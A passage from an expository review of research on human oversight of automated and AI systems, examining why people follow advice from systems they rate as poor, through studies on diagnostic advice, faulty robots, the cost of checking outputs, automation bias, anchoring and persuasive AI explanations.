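Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. Yet the label had no significant effect in either group on how often the final diagnosis was right. Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38 points more often.

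| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right diagnosis in both | 28% | 17% |
| One of each | 44% | 41% |

By these figures, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 62%. Some of those errors would have happened anyway. Gaube and colleagues had no group that worked without advice, so the figures don't show how many mistakes the advice caused.

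The radiologists may have rated the AI's advice lower without thinking it was poor, so this doesn't prove that they distrust AI and follow it regardless. A radiologist who rates a colleague's advice 5.5 and an AI system's advice 5 thinks well of both and has no reason to treat them very differently. Gaube and colleagues say the difference may have been too small to affect decisions. They also suggest that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought, for example because people tend to give answers they consider socially acceptable.

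Nor do physicians always mark AI advice down. In a later X-ray study, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice.

The ratings of wrong advice are more relevant to oversight than the effect of the label. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, twice the difference that the AI label made, so as a group they noticed that something was wrong. They still gave the wrong diagnosis about half of the time. The average ratings fit two explanations. Many radiologists may have doubted the advice and accepted it anyway, or half of them may have spotted the errors, given very low ratings and rejected the advice while the other half noticed nothing.

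Physicians were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. In a hospital, those who doubted a diagnosis could have asked for a second opinion, but the online experiment required them to choose an answer.

### Robots that people had seen go wrong

Chatbots and diagnostic tools give advice about facts. Two robotics experiments tested whether people would carry out a machine's instructions after watching it malfunction.

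*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) compared a robot that worked properly with one that made obvious mistakes. Its companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), describes the set-up. Forty people came one at a time to a real house, where they were to imagine they were visiting a friend for lunch. The friend was out, but the friend's robot was there. For some visitors, it moved smoothly and did what they selected. For others, it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

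The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it supplied.

Visitors rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Most people in both groups followed the requests. Compliance varied with the type of request, and Salem and colleagues suggest that it matters whether an action can be undone. Pouring orange juice into a plant, for example, can't be undone, unlike picking up a laptop.

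The visitors explained their decisions in a questionnaire afterwards. Salem and colleagues classed 26 of the 40 as having been on "autopilot", including one who "thought it was odd but did not question the decision, followed instructions". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and more may have thought this, because nobody asked them directly.

That last group points to a serious problem with the experiment. Visitors may have trusted the researchers to prevent harm, whatever they thought of the robot, or believed that the requests came from the friend. A robot's wrong turns are weak evidence about whether its owner wants the letters thrown out. And with only 40 people in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a fall in compliance from, say, 90% to 60%. It shows that seeing a robot malfunction is not enough to make most people refuse its requests,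 but it does not show that their opinion of the robot had no effect.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) first had participants interact with a robot in an ordinary task, where they could see how it behaved. The researchers then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and participants chose whether to follow the robot's instructions. A later paper on the same line of research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), reports that people tended to follow the robot in emergencies regardless of its earlier mistakes.

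The evacuation experiment is good evidence that people follow a machine after seeing it fail, but much weaker evidence that they follow one they distrust. Someone who sees a robot make a mistake may not conclude that it is a bad guide. They might put a wrong turn down to bad luck, or assume that a robot in a burning building has an emergency mode. The later paper also describes the influence of people's existing attitudes to automation as speculative.

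In other evacuation experiments by members of the group, however, low trust and low reliance went together. After a robot had led people to a meeting room by a slow, roundabout route, most refused to use it in the emergency and said they no longer trusted it. It is still unclear when people will follow a robot that has failed them.

### People who reported trust but kept the decision

People can also say they trust a system and then not follow it. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, asked 360 people from the US and the UK to judge whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. Participants practised on five mushrooms with help from an AI model and a chart of the features behind each prediction. They then rated their trust in the model on a five-point scale from distrust to trust.

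Participants then saw 20 new mushrooms. For each one, they could answer "edible", answer "poisonous", or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction. A correct decision earned 15 points and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group. After each decision, participants learned whether it was correct, and their points affected their pay. At the end they rated their trust again.

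Almost nine in ten participants had said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms, yet participants handed only 35% of the decisions to the AI. This lowered their expected scores, because they were wrong on 44.8% of the mushrooms they judged themselves, while the AI was wrong on 19.67% of those it received. At those error rates, a person in the low-penalty group could expect to gain about 10 points for each mushroom handed over and about 4 for each one kept. A person in the high-penalty group could expect to gain about 7 points for each one handed over and lose about 3 for each one kept. Yet the size of the penalty made no significant difference to how often people delegated.

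Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that people who believe they trust an AI model do not always act on that trust. The timing of the ratings weakens this conclusion. After the practice round, most participants were split between tending to distrust the model and tending to trust it, which fits quite well with their delegating a third of the decisions. Trust was more common after the 20 mushrooms, when participants had seen how well the model did and had no decisions left to delegate. Some of the apparent gap may therefore reflect trust that developed too late to affect their behaviour.

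It is also hard to say what level of delegation would match a given rating. Someone who ticks "I have a tendency to trust the model" isn't committed to handing over half of the decisions, or any other share. The same problem affects the never-right chatbot, since there is no set rate at which a person who gives an assistant 2.5 out of 7 should agree with it. Researchers can show that one group trusts a system less than another and follows it just as often, but they can't measure the gap between trust and reliance by subtracting a percentage from a rating.

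The mushroom experiment may have found too little reliance, while the chatbot and X-ray experiments found too much, partly because its participants had to choose whether to delegate a decision without seeing the AI's answer. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the participants who judged students saw the AI's answer on the screen and agreed with it 73% of the time. People may be reluctant to hand over a decision but quick to accept an answer they can already see. If so, the mushroom results are better evidence of whether people will adopt an AI system than of whether they will catch its errors, because overseers usually see the system's output.

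### Low ratings and high reliance in the same people

Group figures can sometimes prove that people followed a system they distrusted. If 70% of a group rate a tool as poor and 60% follow it, at least 30% must do both, because the two shares add up to 130%.

Jones and colleagues give average ratings for Experiment 1 instead of the share of people with a low opinion, but similar reasoning works. The 37 people with the never-right assistant gave it an average of 2.5, so their ratings add up to about 92.5. Twenty-two of them switched to its answer in the last conversation. To make those 22 look as trusting as possible, suppose that the other 15 all gave the lowest rating, a 1. The average rating among the 22 would then be

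(92.5 − 15)/22 ≈ 3.5

which is still below the scale's midpoint of 4. Even allowing for rounding, at least three of the 22 must have rated the assistant below the midpoint. That is the minimum, and it requires everyone who resisted the assistant to have given it the worst possible score. If the people who followed it were about as sceptical as the people who didn't, most of the 22 followed an assistant they had rated as poor.

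However, each of them made only one such decision. The experiment shows that people can follow an assistant once and then report a low opinion of it, but not that they would keep following it for weeks.

The other experiments allow only a rougher count of people who followed systems they had rated as poor. Salem and colleagues report that most people followed the faulty robot's requests despite recognising that it was faulty, so many of them probably rated it low and still complied. Gaube and colleagues collected a rating and a diagnosis from the same physician for every X-ray, which is the kind of data required for such a count, but they compared ratings and accuracy as averages across physicians. The evacuation experiment showed people a robot's mistakes, but only asking them would have shown what they thought of it.

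At least three people rated a system as poor and followed it anyway, and probably a few dozen did so across the chatbot and robot experiments. Jones and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone could replace the minimum for their experiment with an exact count.

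## When does it make sense to rely on a system one distrusts?

Relying on a system one distrusts makes sense when every alternative is worse. The people who rated a chatbot or a robot as poor and followed it anyway may have made a mistake, but their low ratings alone don't show that. Someone can expect a system to be wrong often and still have no better way to get an answer. They can also suspect an error and judge that looking for it would take more effort than it would save.

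### Trust compared with confidence in oneself

A person who can do a task by hand or leave it to a machine has to weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray built their 1994 model on this comparison. Suppose one operator rates their trust in an automatic controller at 4 out of 10 and their confidence in their own manual control at 2, while a colleague gives ratings of 7 and 9. The operator has good reason to leave the controller on and the colleague has good reason to switch it off, although their trust ratings alone would suggest the opposite.

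Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the doctoral dissertation behind the 1994 article, describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. The plant developed faults, and the operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. The time-series equation that accounted for most of the variation in their reliance had roughly this form:

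automatic use now = a × (automatic use before) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + noise

The bias term is an operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control, and it corresponded to the operator's general attitude to automation. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results.

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) simulates the same comparison. The simulated operator's trust moves gradually towards what they believe about the controller, and their self-confidence moves towards what they believe about their own skill. Their preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. They switch to manual control only when this preference falls below −θ, and back to automatic only when it rises above θ. Gao and Lee set θ at 0.27, with trust and self-confidence running roughly from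 0 to 1. An operator with trust of 0.5 and self-confidence of 0.7 would therefore leave the controller on if it was already running, because their preference of −0.2 is still above −0.27.

Across the simulated operators, the chance of using automatic control followed an S-shaped curve,

chance = 1/(1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

where x is trust minus self-confidence. The chance is about 25% when trust is 0.3 below self-confidence, 61% when they are equal, and 88% when trust is 0.3 above. The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how 24 real people ran a similar plant. That is less impressive than it sounds, because Gao and Lee chose some of the settings to fit those same people.

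### Patton's three experiments

Patton tested the comparison in three experiments in which people chose whether to switch an aid on. In Experiment 1, 150 students matched package barcodes while dispatching trucks as they filled up. The aid signalled when a truck was ready and was right for 13 of 15 trucks. After trying the task with and without the aid, students chose twice whether to have it on.

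Students who never switched the system on trusted it less than the others, but those who used it once trusted it about as much as those who used it both times. Self-confidence differed across all three groups and was lower in the groups that used the system more. The difference between self-confidence and trust followed the same pattern.

On average, the students rated their self-confidence about a point above their trust in the aid, on a ten-point scale, but they still switched it on more than half of the time. This may be because the aid only gave a signal, which a student could ignore. A second opinion on the screen has little downside, even if one thinks it is worse than one's own.

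In Experiment 2, 50 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to identify which of the other ships was hunting or shadowing it. The aid highlighted suspects. Use of the aid correlated at .25 with trust and .27 with trust minus self-confidence. Neither correlation was statistically significant, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that reliance depends on how trust compares with self-confidence.

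The best evidence comes from Experiment 3, in which 86 people did the same task with 2, 15 or 28 other ships. Use of the aid had a correlation of .12 with trust, −.28 with self-confidence, and .32 with trust minus self-confidence. Across the whole experiment, people switched the aid on 45% of the time with 2 ships and 78% of the time with 15. Yet in the group that went from 2 ships to 15, average trust in the aid barely changed (3.20 to 3.21), while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43.

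Even so, a correlation of .32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in use, and self-confidence alone predicts use nearly as well. With 2 ships, the difference between trust and self-confidence had almost no predictive value. The number of ships also predicted use separately from self-confidence, so people weren't responding only to doubts about their own ability.

Patton also cites contrary evidence from a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Patton suggests the results differ because Wiczorek and Meyer's aid was always present, whereas Patton's participants chose whether to switch theirs on. If so, comparing people's trust in a system with their self-confidence is a better guide to whether they will start using it than to whether an overseer will accept an output already on the screen.

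The alternative to a distrusted system may also be another person. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they used AI more. They worried about looking incompetent in front of a teaching assistant, or needed help when nobody was available. One who called AI terrible at maths explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the students' use of AI was self-reported. But the reasoning is sound, because an unreliable answer can be better than none when nobody is available to help.

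### Following a poor system when it disagrees

Suppose a person has to answer a question with two options. They think the system is right only 65% of the time, and that they themselves are right only 55% of the time. They also think their errors are independent of the system's, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

When the person and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the system is right and the person wrong is 0.65 × 0.45, or about 29%. The chance that the person is right and the system wrong is 0.35 × 0.55, or about 19%. The system is therefore right in about 60% of disagreements (29/48). The person should follow it, even though they expect it to be wrong in about four disagreements out of ten.

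In general, if the system is right with probability s and the person with probability p, the system's share of the disagreements is

s(1 − p) / [s(1 − p) + p(1 − s)]

This is above one half whenever s is greater than p. The system's absolute quality doesn't matter, so rating it "poor" doesn't settle whether to follow it.

Here p is the person's confidence in their answer to the particular question. If they are 80% sure, and the system is no better than usual on such questions, the share of disagreements in which the system is right falls to about 32%, so they should keep their own answer. Someone who is less accurate than the system overall can therefore still do better than it, if they can tell when they are likely to be right.

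Someone who can't tell who is right when they disagree with the system, and so always follows it, is right 65% of the time. This is a sensible way to answer questions, since they would be right only 55% of the time on their own. But it achieves nothing as oversight, because the final answers are the same as if the system had worked alone.

### When a check costs more than it saves

Beyond comparing first impressions, an overseer can often open the source document, redo the calculation or call the customer. These checks take effort, and they may find nothing or miss an error.

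Suppose an output is wrong with probability q, a check catches an error with probability d, and an uncaught error causes a loss L. Without a check, the expected loss is qL. With a check that costs k, the expected total is k + q(1 − d)L, because some errors still get through. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule: skip the check when

k > q × d × L

Suppose a reviewer approves an AI system's decisions on insurance claims. The reviewer thinks 10% of the decisions are wrong, and a check catches 60% of the errors. If an uncaught error costs the reviewer £50 in later work, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × £50 = £3. A six-minute check at £40 an hour costs £4, so the reviewer approves every decision without checking, despite distrusting the system.

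But suppose each wrong decision also costs the claimant £500. The same check is then worth 0.10 × 0.60 × £500 = £30 to the claimant. Over 1,000 claims, skipping the checks saves the reviewer £4,000 of time and costs them £3,000 in later work, a net gain of £1,000. Claimants lose £30,000 on the 60 errors that the checks would have caught.

The reviewer's choice makes sense for the reviewer, but oversight exists to protect the people making the claims, so any judgement of whether it works must also count their losses. An employer can bring the reviewer's interests closer to theirs by making checks less burdensome or by making missed errors matter more to the reviewer, whereas quotas and time limits add to the burden of each check.

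Checking is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent internet connections, paywalled journals and the price of mobile data among the obstacles to verifying a chatbot's answer in poorer regions. It also cites an earlier survey in which people in emerging economies were more likely to worry about accuracy. The people who most doubt a chatbot's answers may therefore be the least able to check them.

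### How long to check

Under the rule above, a check is all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a worker should spend looking for an error in an AI draft. If the draft contains an error, the worker's chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In the paper's example, κ is five minutes, repairing an error the worker finds takes ten minutes, and dealing with a missed one takes 600 minutes.

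The worker should then skip the check altogether if the error rate is below

κ/(loss − repair time) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

Above that rate, checking time should grow with the logarithm of the error rate. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, each draft should get about 12 minutes of checking, and about 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error.

Lijo notes that someone other than the worker often bears the consequences of missed errors. If the worker loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold becomes 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. A worker who knows that one draft in ten is wrong then gains nothing personally by checking, and nearly 12 times as many errors get through.

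Lijo also calculates how much time a mistaken belief about the error rate wastes. A worker who thinks this system is wrong 1% of the time checks for less than a minute and wastes about 33 minutes per draft, including the time spent on missed errors. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor wastes about 7 minutes. Too much distrust therefore wastes less time than too little, provided it leads to checking. It did in one of Lee's pasteurisation experiments, where operators more often monitored the controllers they distrusted.

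Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers that checked drafts against company filings. When their instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when the stated rate was accurate. This isn't direct evidence about people, and even the AI reviewers tended to check everything or nothing rather than adjust their effort gradually, as they should under the model.

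### Experiments that changed the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people respond to the effort of checking. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Participants practised with feedback, then worked without it.

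When the AI gave only its suggestion, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. This fits the idea that people rely on the AI to save the effort of checking, since a bigger maze takes longer to check. It also fits the idea that they rely on it when they trust it more than themselves, since they are less sure of their own route through a bigger maze.

Other studies separated the two better by keeping the mazes the same and changing how easy the AI's answer was to check. Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, where a wrong path went through a wall. Others got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the highlighted path. In the largest mazes, the highlighted path also reduced overreliance compared with the suggestion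 alone, but it made no clear difference in the small and medium ones.

A third kind of explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that at least some overreliance comes from the effort of checking for errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward, giving 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer in the largest mazes. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. The rule for skipping checks helps to explain why. If the AI is wrong about one time in five, even a perfect check is worth only 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. The usual pay in these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so the small bonus justifies less than a second of checking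 per maze and the large one justifies 30 seconds.

These results are good evidence that people rely on AI less when checking takes less effort or is more rewarding, but they don't show that people check the right amount. The AI's explanations also made every error visible on the maze, which real AI systems rarely do. The participants were online workers with little at stake, some of whom enjoyed the mazes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that people may behave differently in medicine or law.

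### Where this defence fails

Relying on a distrusted system is hard to justify when a person has already formed an answer and thinks their own judgement is better. If they think they are right 65% of the time and the system 55%, they should expect the system to be right in only about 40% of their disagreements. Accepting its answer also saves no effort, since they have already done the work. Reliance is even harder to justify for the students who kept following a chatbot that was always wrong, because on a question with two options, its constant errors were a reason to choose the other answer.

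The overseer might still have a personal reason to accept the system's output, such as avoiding the justification that Polish counsellors had to type before they could change a profile. That explains the reliance but doesn't make the output more likely to be right.

When the person and the system share errors, their agreement is much less reassuring and they disagree less often. Shared errors don't weaken the case for following the better judge when they do disagree. In the earlier example, the person is right 55% of the time and the system is right 65% of the time. Suppose the person is also wrong on every question that the system gets wrong.

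| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often they disagree | 48.5% | 10% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 69% | 61% |
| Share of the system's errors on which the person has the right answer | 55% | 0% |

When a person shares the system's errors, their disagreements never reveal a mistake by the system. The person might see agreement in 90% of cases and conclude that both are doing well, even though 39% of the agreed answers are wrong. A reviewer who learned the job from the same manuals that shaped the system's training data might be in a similar position. Shared errors also lower the catch rate d in the rule for checking. As d approaches zero, skipping every check becomes sensible, and oversight catches almost no errors whether or not the person checks.

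The defence also depends on beliefs that may be wrong. Participants in Patton's second experiment identified the hostile ship 26% of the time alone and 43% with the aid. Yet those who did worst alone were no more likely to switch the aid on (the correlation was .007). After each trial, participants learned whether their answer was right, but not whether they or the aid had made the error, so they had no easy way to compare the two.

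People can go a long time without comparing a system's performance with their own. In Gao and Lee's simulation, operators could observe the automatic controller throughout but could judge their own skill only by switching to manual control. Initial doubts about the controller therefore had little effect on how much they used it, while initial doubts about their own skill had a large effect. An overseer who approves everything because they think they couldn't do better likewise never sees how well they would have done.

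The claims reviewer's estimate that 10% of decisions are wrong needs testing too. If the true figure were 30%, a check would be worth £9 to the reviewer, more than twice what it costs, but a reviewer who skips every check won't find out. It also takes a lot of evidence to show that a system is good enough to leave unchecked. By Lijo's calculation, a worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. An occasional check can therefore be worth making even if it loses £1, because it tests the estimate that the reviewer uses to justify skipping the rest.

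## Which psychological processes sustain reliance despite distrust?

Some people rely on a system they distrust even when they have no good reason to rely on it, and psychologists have described several processes that could explain this. People may overlook the evidence against an output, start from the output and adjust too little, blend it with their own view, like automation more than they say, or find the system's explanation convincing. Good evidence supports most of these processes, but researchers have rarely tested them in people who had already said they distrusted the system.

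### Overlooking the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other available evidence. A related problem, complacency, is checking an automated system too little, usually because it seems to work well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on both and explains them largely as failures of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

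In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. If complacency causes reliance, distrust should reduce that reliance, because someone who expects a system to fail has a reason to keep checking it.

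Knowing that a system is fallible doesn't always stop people from relying on it when it fails. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew it was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce an event, these students responded to it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. The researchers didn't ask the students whether they distrusted the computer, and most had little reason to distrust it.

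An experiment with airline pilots came closer to testing stated distrust. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave pilots in a simulator a false alert of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Yet the same pilots told interviewers that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down. Some also remembered seeing other signs of a fire that never appeared. Insisting on confirmation doesn't protect pilots who wrongly believe they have seen it.

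People can also miss an error while looking at the evidence for it. In simulations of process control that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, some people followed a wrong automated diagnosis after opening the readings that contradicted it. They had looked at the numbers without taking in what they meant. Distrust might get someone to open the readings, but they may still not notice the contradiction. Anyone reviewing a record of which screens they opened would wrongly conclude that they had checked thoroughly.

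In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) recorded trust and checking together. Forty people in a driving simulator could watch YouTube while the car drove itself. Eight times during each drive, a voice asked how much they trusted the system at that moment. In simulated bad weather, with the car swerving slightly and money at stake, drivers reported less trust, took over more often and watched the road more.

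Distrust appears to have made drivers watch the road more, as it should. However, everyone did the easy drive first, so the order of the drives may have affected the result, and heavy rain is a reason to watch the road however much a driver trusts the car.

In the final drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell at once and recovered gradually, but their monitoring rose when the swerving began and fell as soon as it stopped. For a while, they still reported reduced trust but no longer paid extra attention. Their monitoring seems to have depended more on visible danger than on their opinion of the car. Someone reviewing an AI system's paperwork rarely gets such an obvious signal.

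### Starting from the system's answer

Anchoring means starting from a number or answer one has already seen and adjusting too little from it. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, though nobody had any reason to trust the wheel. If AI outputs work the same way, they will influence even people who completely distrust them.

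*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports the largest recent test of when to show people an AI system's answer. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. In another, 153 primary care physicians typed in diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. About half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. The others saw the suggestion from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden.

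Whether participants saw the AI's answer first made no difference to their final accuracy on average. But Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI first raised their share among the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this increase wasn't significant after statistical controls. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who also read a written explanation of the AI's answer. Xu describes this as particularly strong deference in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia University).

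That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small comparison. The physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is about four people. Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in their student-records experiment, where people who answered first accepted more wrong predictions. Anchoring is well established, but it is still unclear whether asking overseers to answer first protects them from it. Neither experiment selected people who distrusted the AI, so the idea that anchoring overcomes distrust is an inference from cases like the wheel.

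### Blending two answers

When the answer is a number, people don't have to choose between their own view and the system's. They can settle somewhere in between. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate how much of a moving pattern was blue and how much was orange. They then saw a computer's recommendation, gave a second estimate, and learned the right answer. The weight a person put on the advice was

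weight = (second estimate − first estimate)/(recommendation − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 46% blue, sees a recommendation of 54% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

People gave accurate recommendations an average weight of 0.57. The weight fell to 0.32 when the recommendations became worse than people's own estimates, and rose to 0.46 when they improved again. So people responded to the quality of the advice. But even when the recommendations were off by an average of 5.0 percentage points and people's own first estimates by only 2.9, they still moved about a third of the way towards the recommendation.

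This wasn't necessarily a mistake. If two estimates have independent errors that cancel out on average, the best weight to put on the advice is

own error variance/(own error variance + advice error variance)

The poor recommendations were spread evenly within 10 points of the truth, which gives a variance of about 33. If people's own errors followed a bell curve, an average error of 2.9 corresponds to a variance of about 13. The best weight for the poor advice was therefore 13/(13 + 33), or about 0.28, and people gave it a similar weight of 0.32. Their second estimates were slightly more accurate than their first. The weight they gave the accurate advice was further from the best value, which was about 0.95.

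Blending is more dangerous when an output is wrong for a specific reason. Suppose a surveyor values a house at £300,000 and an AI system estimates £400,000 because it has used the wrong floor area. If the surveyor gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.32, the final valuation is £332,000. Greater distrust would lower the weight, but any weight above zero would leave part of the error in the valuation. To remove it, the surveyor needs to find the wrong floor area and reject the AI's figure.

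Few people in the experiment treated a large disagreement as a warning. Love and colleagues looked for participants who gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. That pattern best described 10 people in the first accurate phase and 17 in the last, but no one in both. On average, people still moved halfway towards the first poor recommendation, which arrived before they could learn that the advice had deteriorated. Love and colleagues didn't ask about trust, so it's unknown whether people who said they distrusted the computer would have given its advice less weight.

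### Attitudes that people don't report

An implicit attitude is one that shows in quick, automatic responses. A common test times how fast people sort words when, for example, "automation" shares a key with pleasant words and then with unpleasant ones. Someone who says they are wary of machines might still respond to them favourably.

In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) tested people's implicit attitudes before an X-ray screening task with an automated aid. These attitudes did not correlate significantly with people's stated tendency to trust machines, but they predicted trust in the aid when its performance was ambiguous. The researchers concluded that people may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do.

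A hidden liking for automation could explain reliance despite distrust only if it raised a person's reliance while leaving their trust rating low. If it raises both, it may help explain why the person trusts automation, but their rating and their reliance will still match.

Implicit attitudes are not always more favourable than stated ones. *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (Koch, 2017) found a weak negative relationship between implicit and stated attitudes to robots among 53 people. *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* found reservations about trusting a robot over a human on an implicit test, whereas questionnaire answers varied with how reliably the robot behaved. Such reservations should lead people to rely on robots less than their ratings suggest. Implicit attitudes are therefore the weakest of these explanations for why people follow systems they distrust.

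### Convincing explanations

Xu and colleagues also varied what people saw alongside the AI's suggestion. Some saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the part of the photograph that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. This table shows how many percentage points the public's accuracy changed with the AI's help.

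| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, seeing its prediction without an explanation lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 points. Adding an explanation had a fairly small further effect, lowering accuracy by about 5 more points after statistical controls (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

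People who saw written explanations still improved the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the prediction, because the AI was right 10 times out of 12. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the version that left people worst at catching errors.

The language model wrote each explanation to support the AI's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves had different shapes. This was plausible, and anyone looking at the photograph could agree. Xu says in Columbia University's account that, for a less experienced user, an explanation may become part of the evidence. This could lead people to rely on an AI they distrust, because they may check the photograph, see the uneven shape, and accept the diagnosis on what feels like their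 own judgement.

The best evidence on this point comes from the third of Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments, in which students had good reason to distrust an assistant because they had watched it fail four times. They still switched to its wrong answer more often after a conversation than after a bare hint.

AI systems don't seem to persuade people by being friendly. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the UK read that experts wanted a fictional city to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Some versions of the assistant praised people's questions and used emojis, and some drew analogies from people's jobs or hobbies.

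Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and neither warmth nor personal analogies made a detectable difference. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. The plain, impersonal assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most.

Every version used the same arguments, which were apparently enough. But the budget had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people accepted errors. Participants also rated the assistant's competence at about 5 out of 7 on average, so most probably didn't distrust it.

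### Where training and expertise helped

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that neither practice nor training reliably removes them. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience caught more automation failures than nonpilots but still showed complacency.

A recent trial suggests that the same is true of training in using language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In summer 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. According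 to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning when all the recommendations were sound and 73.3% when half were flawed, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is an average over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

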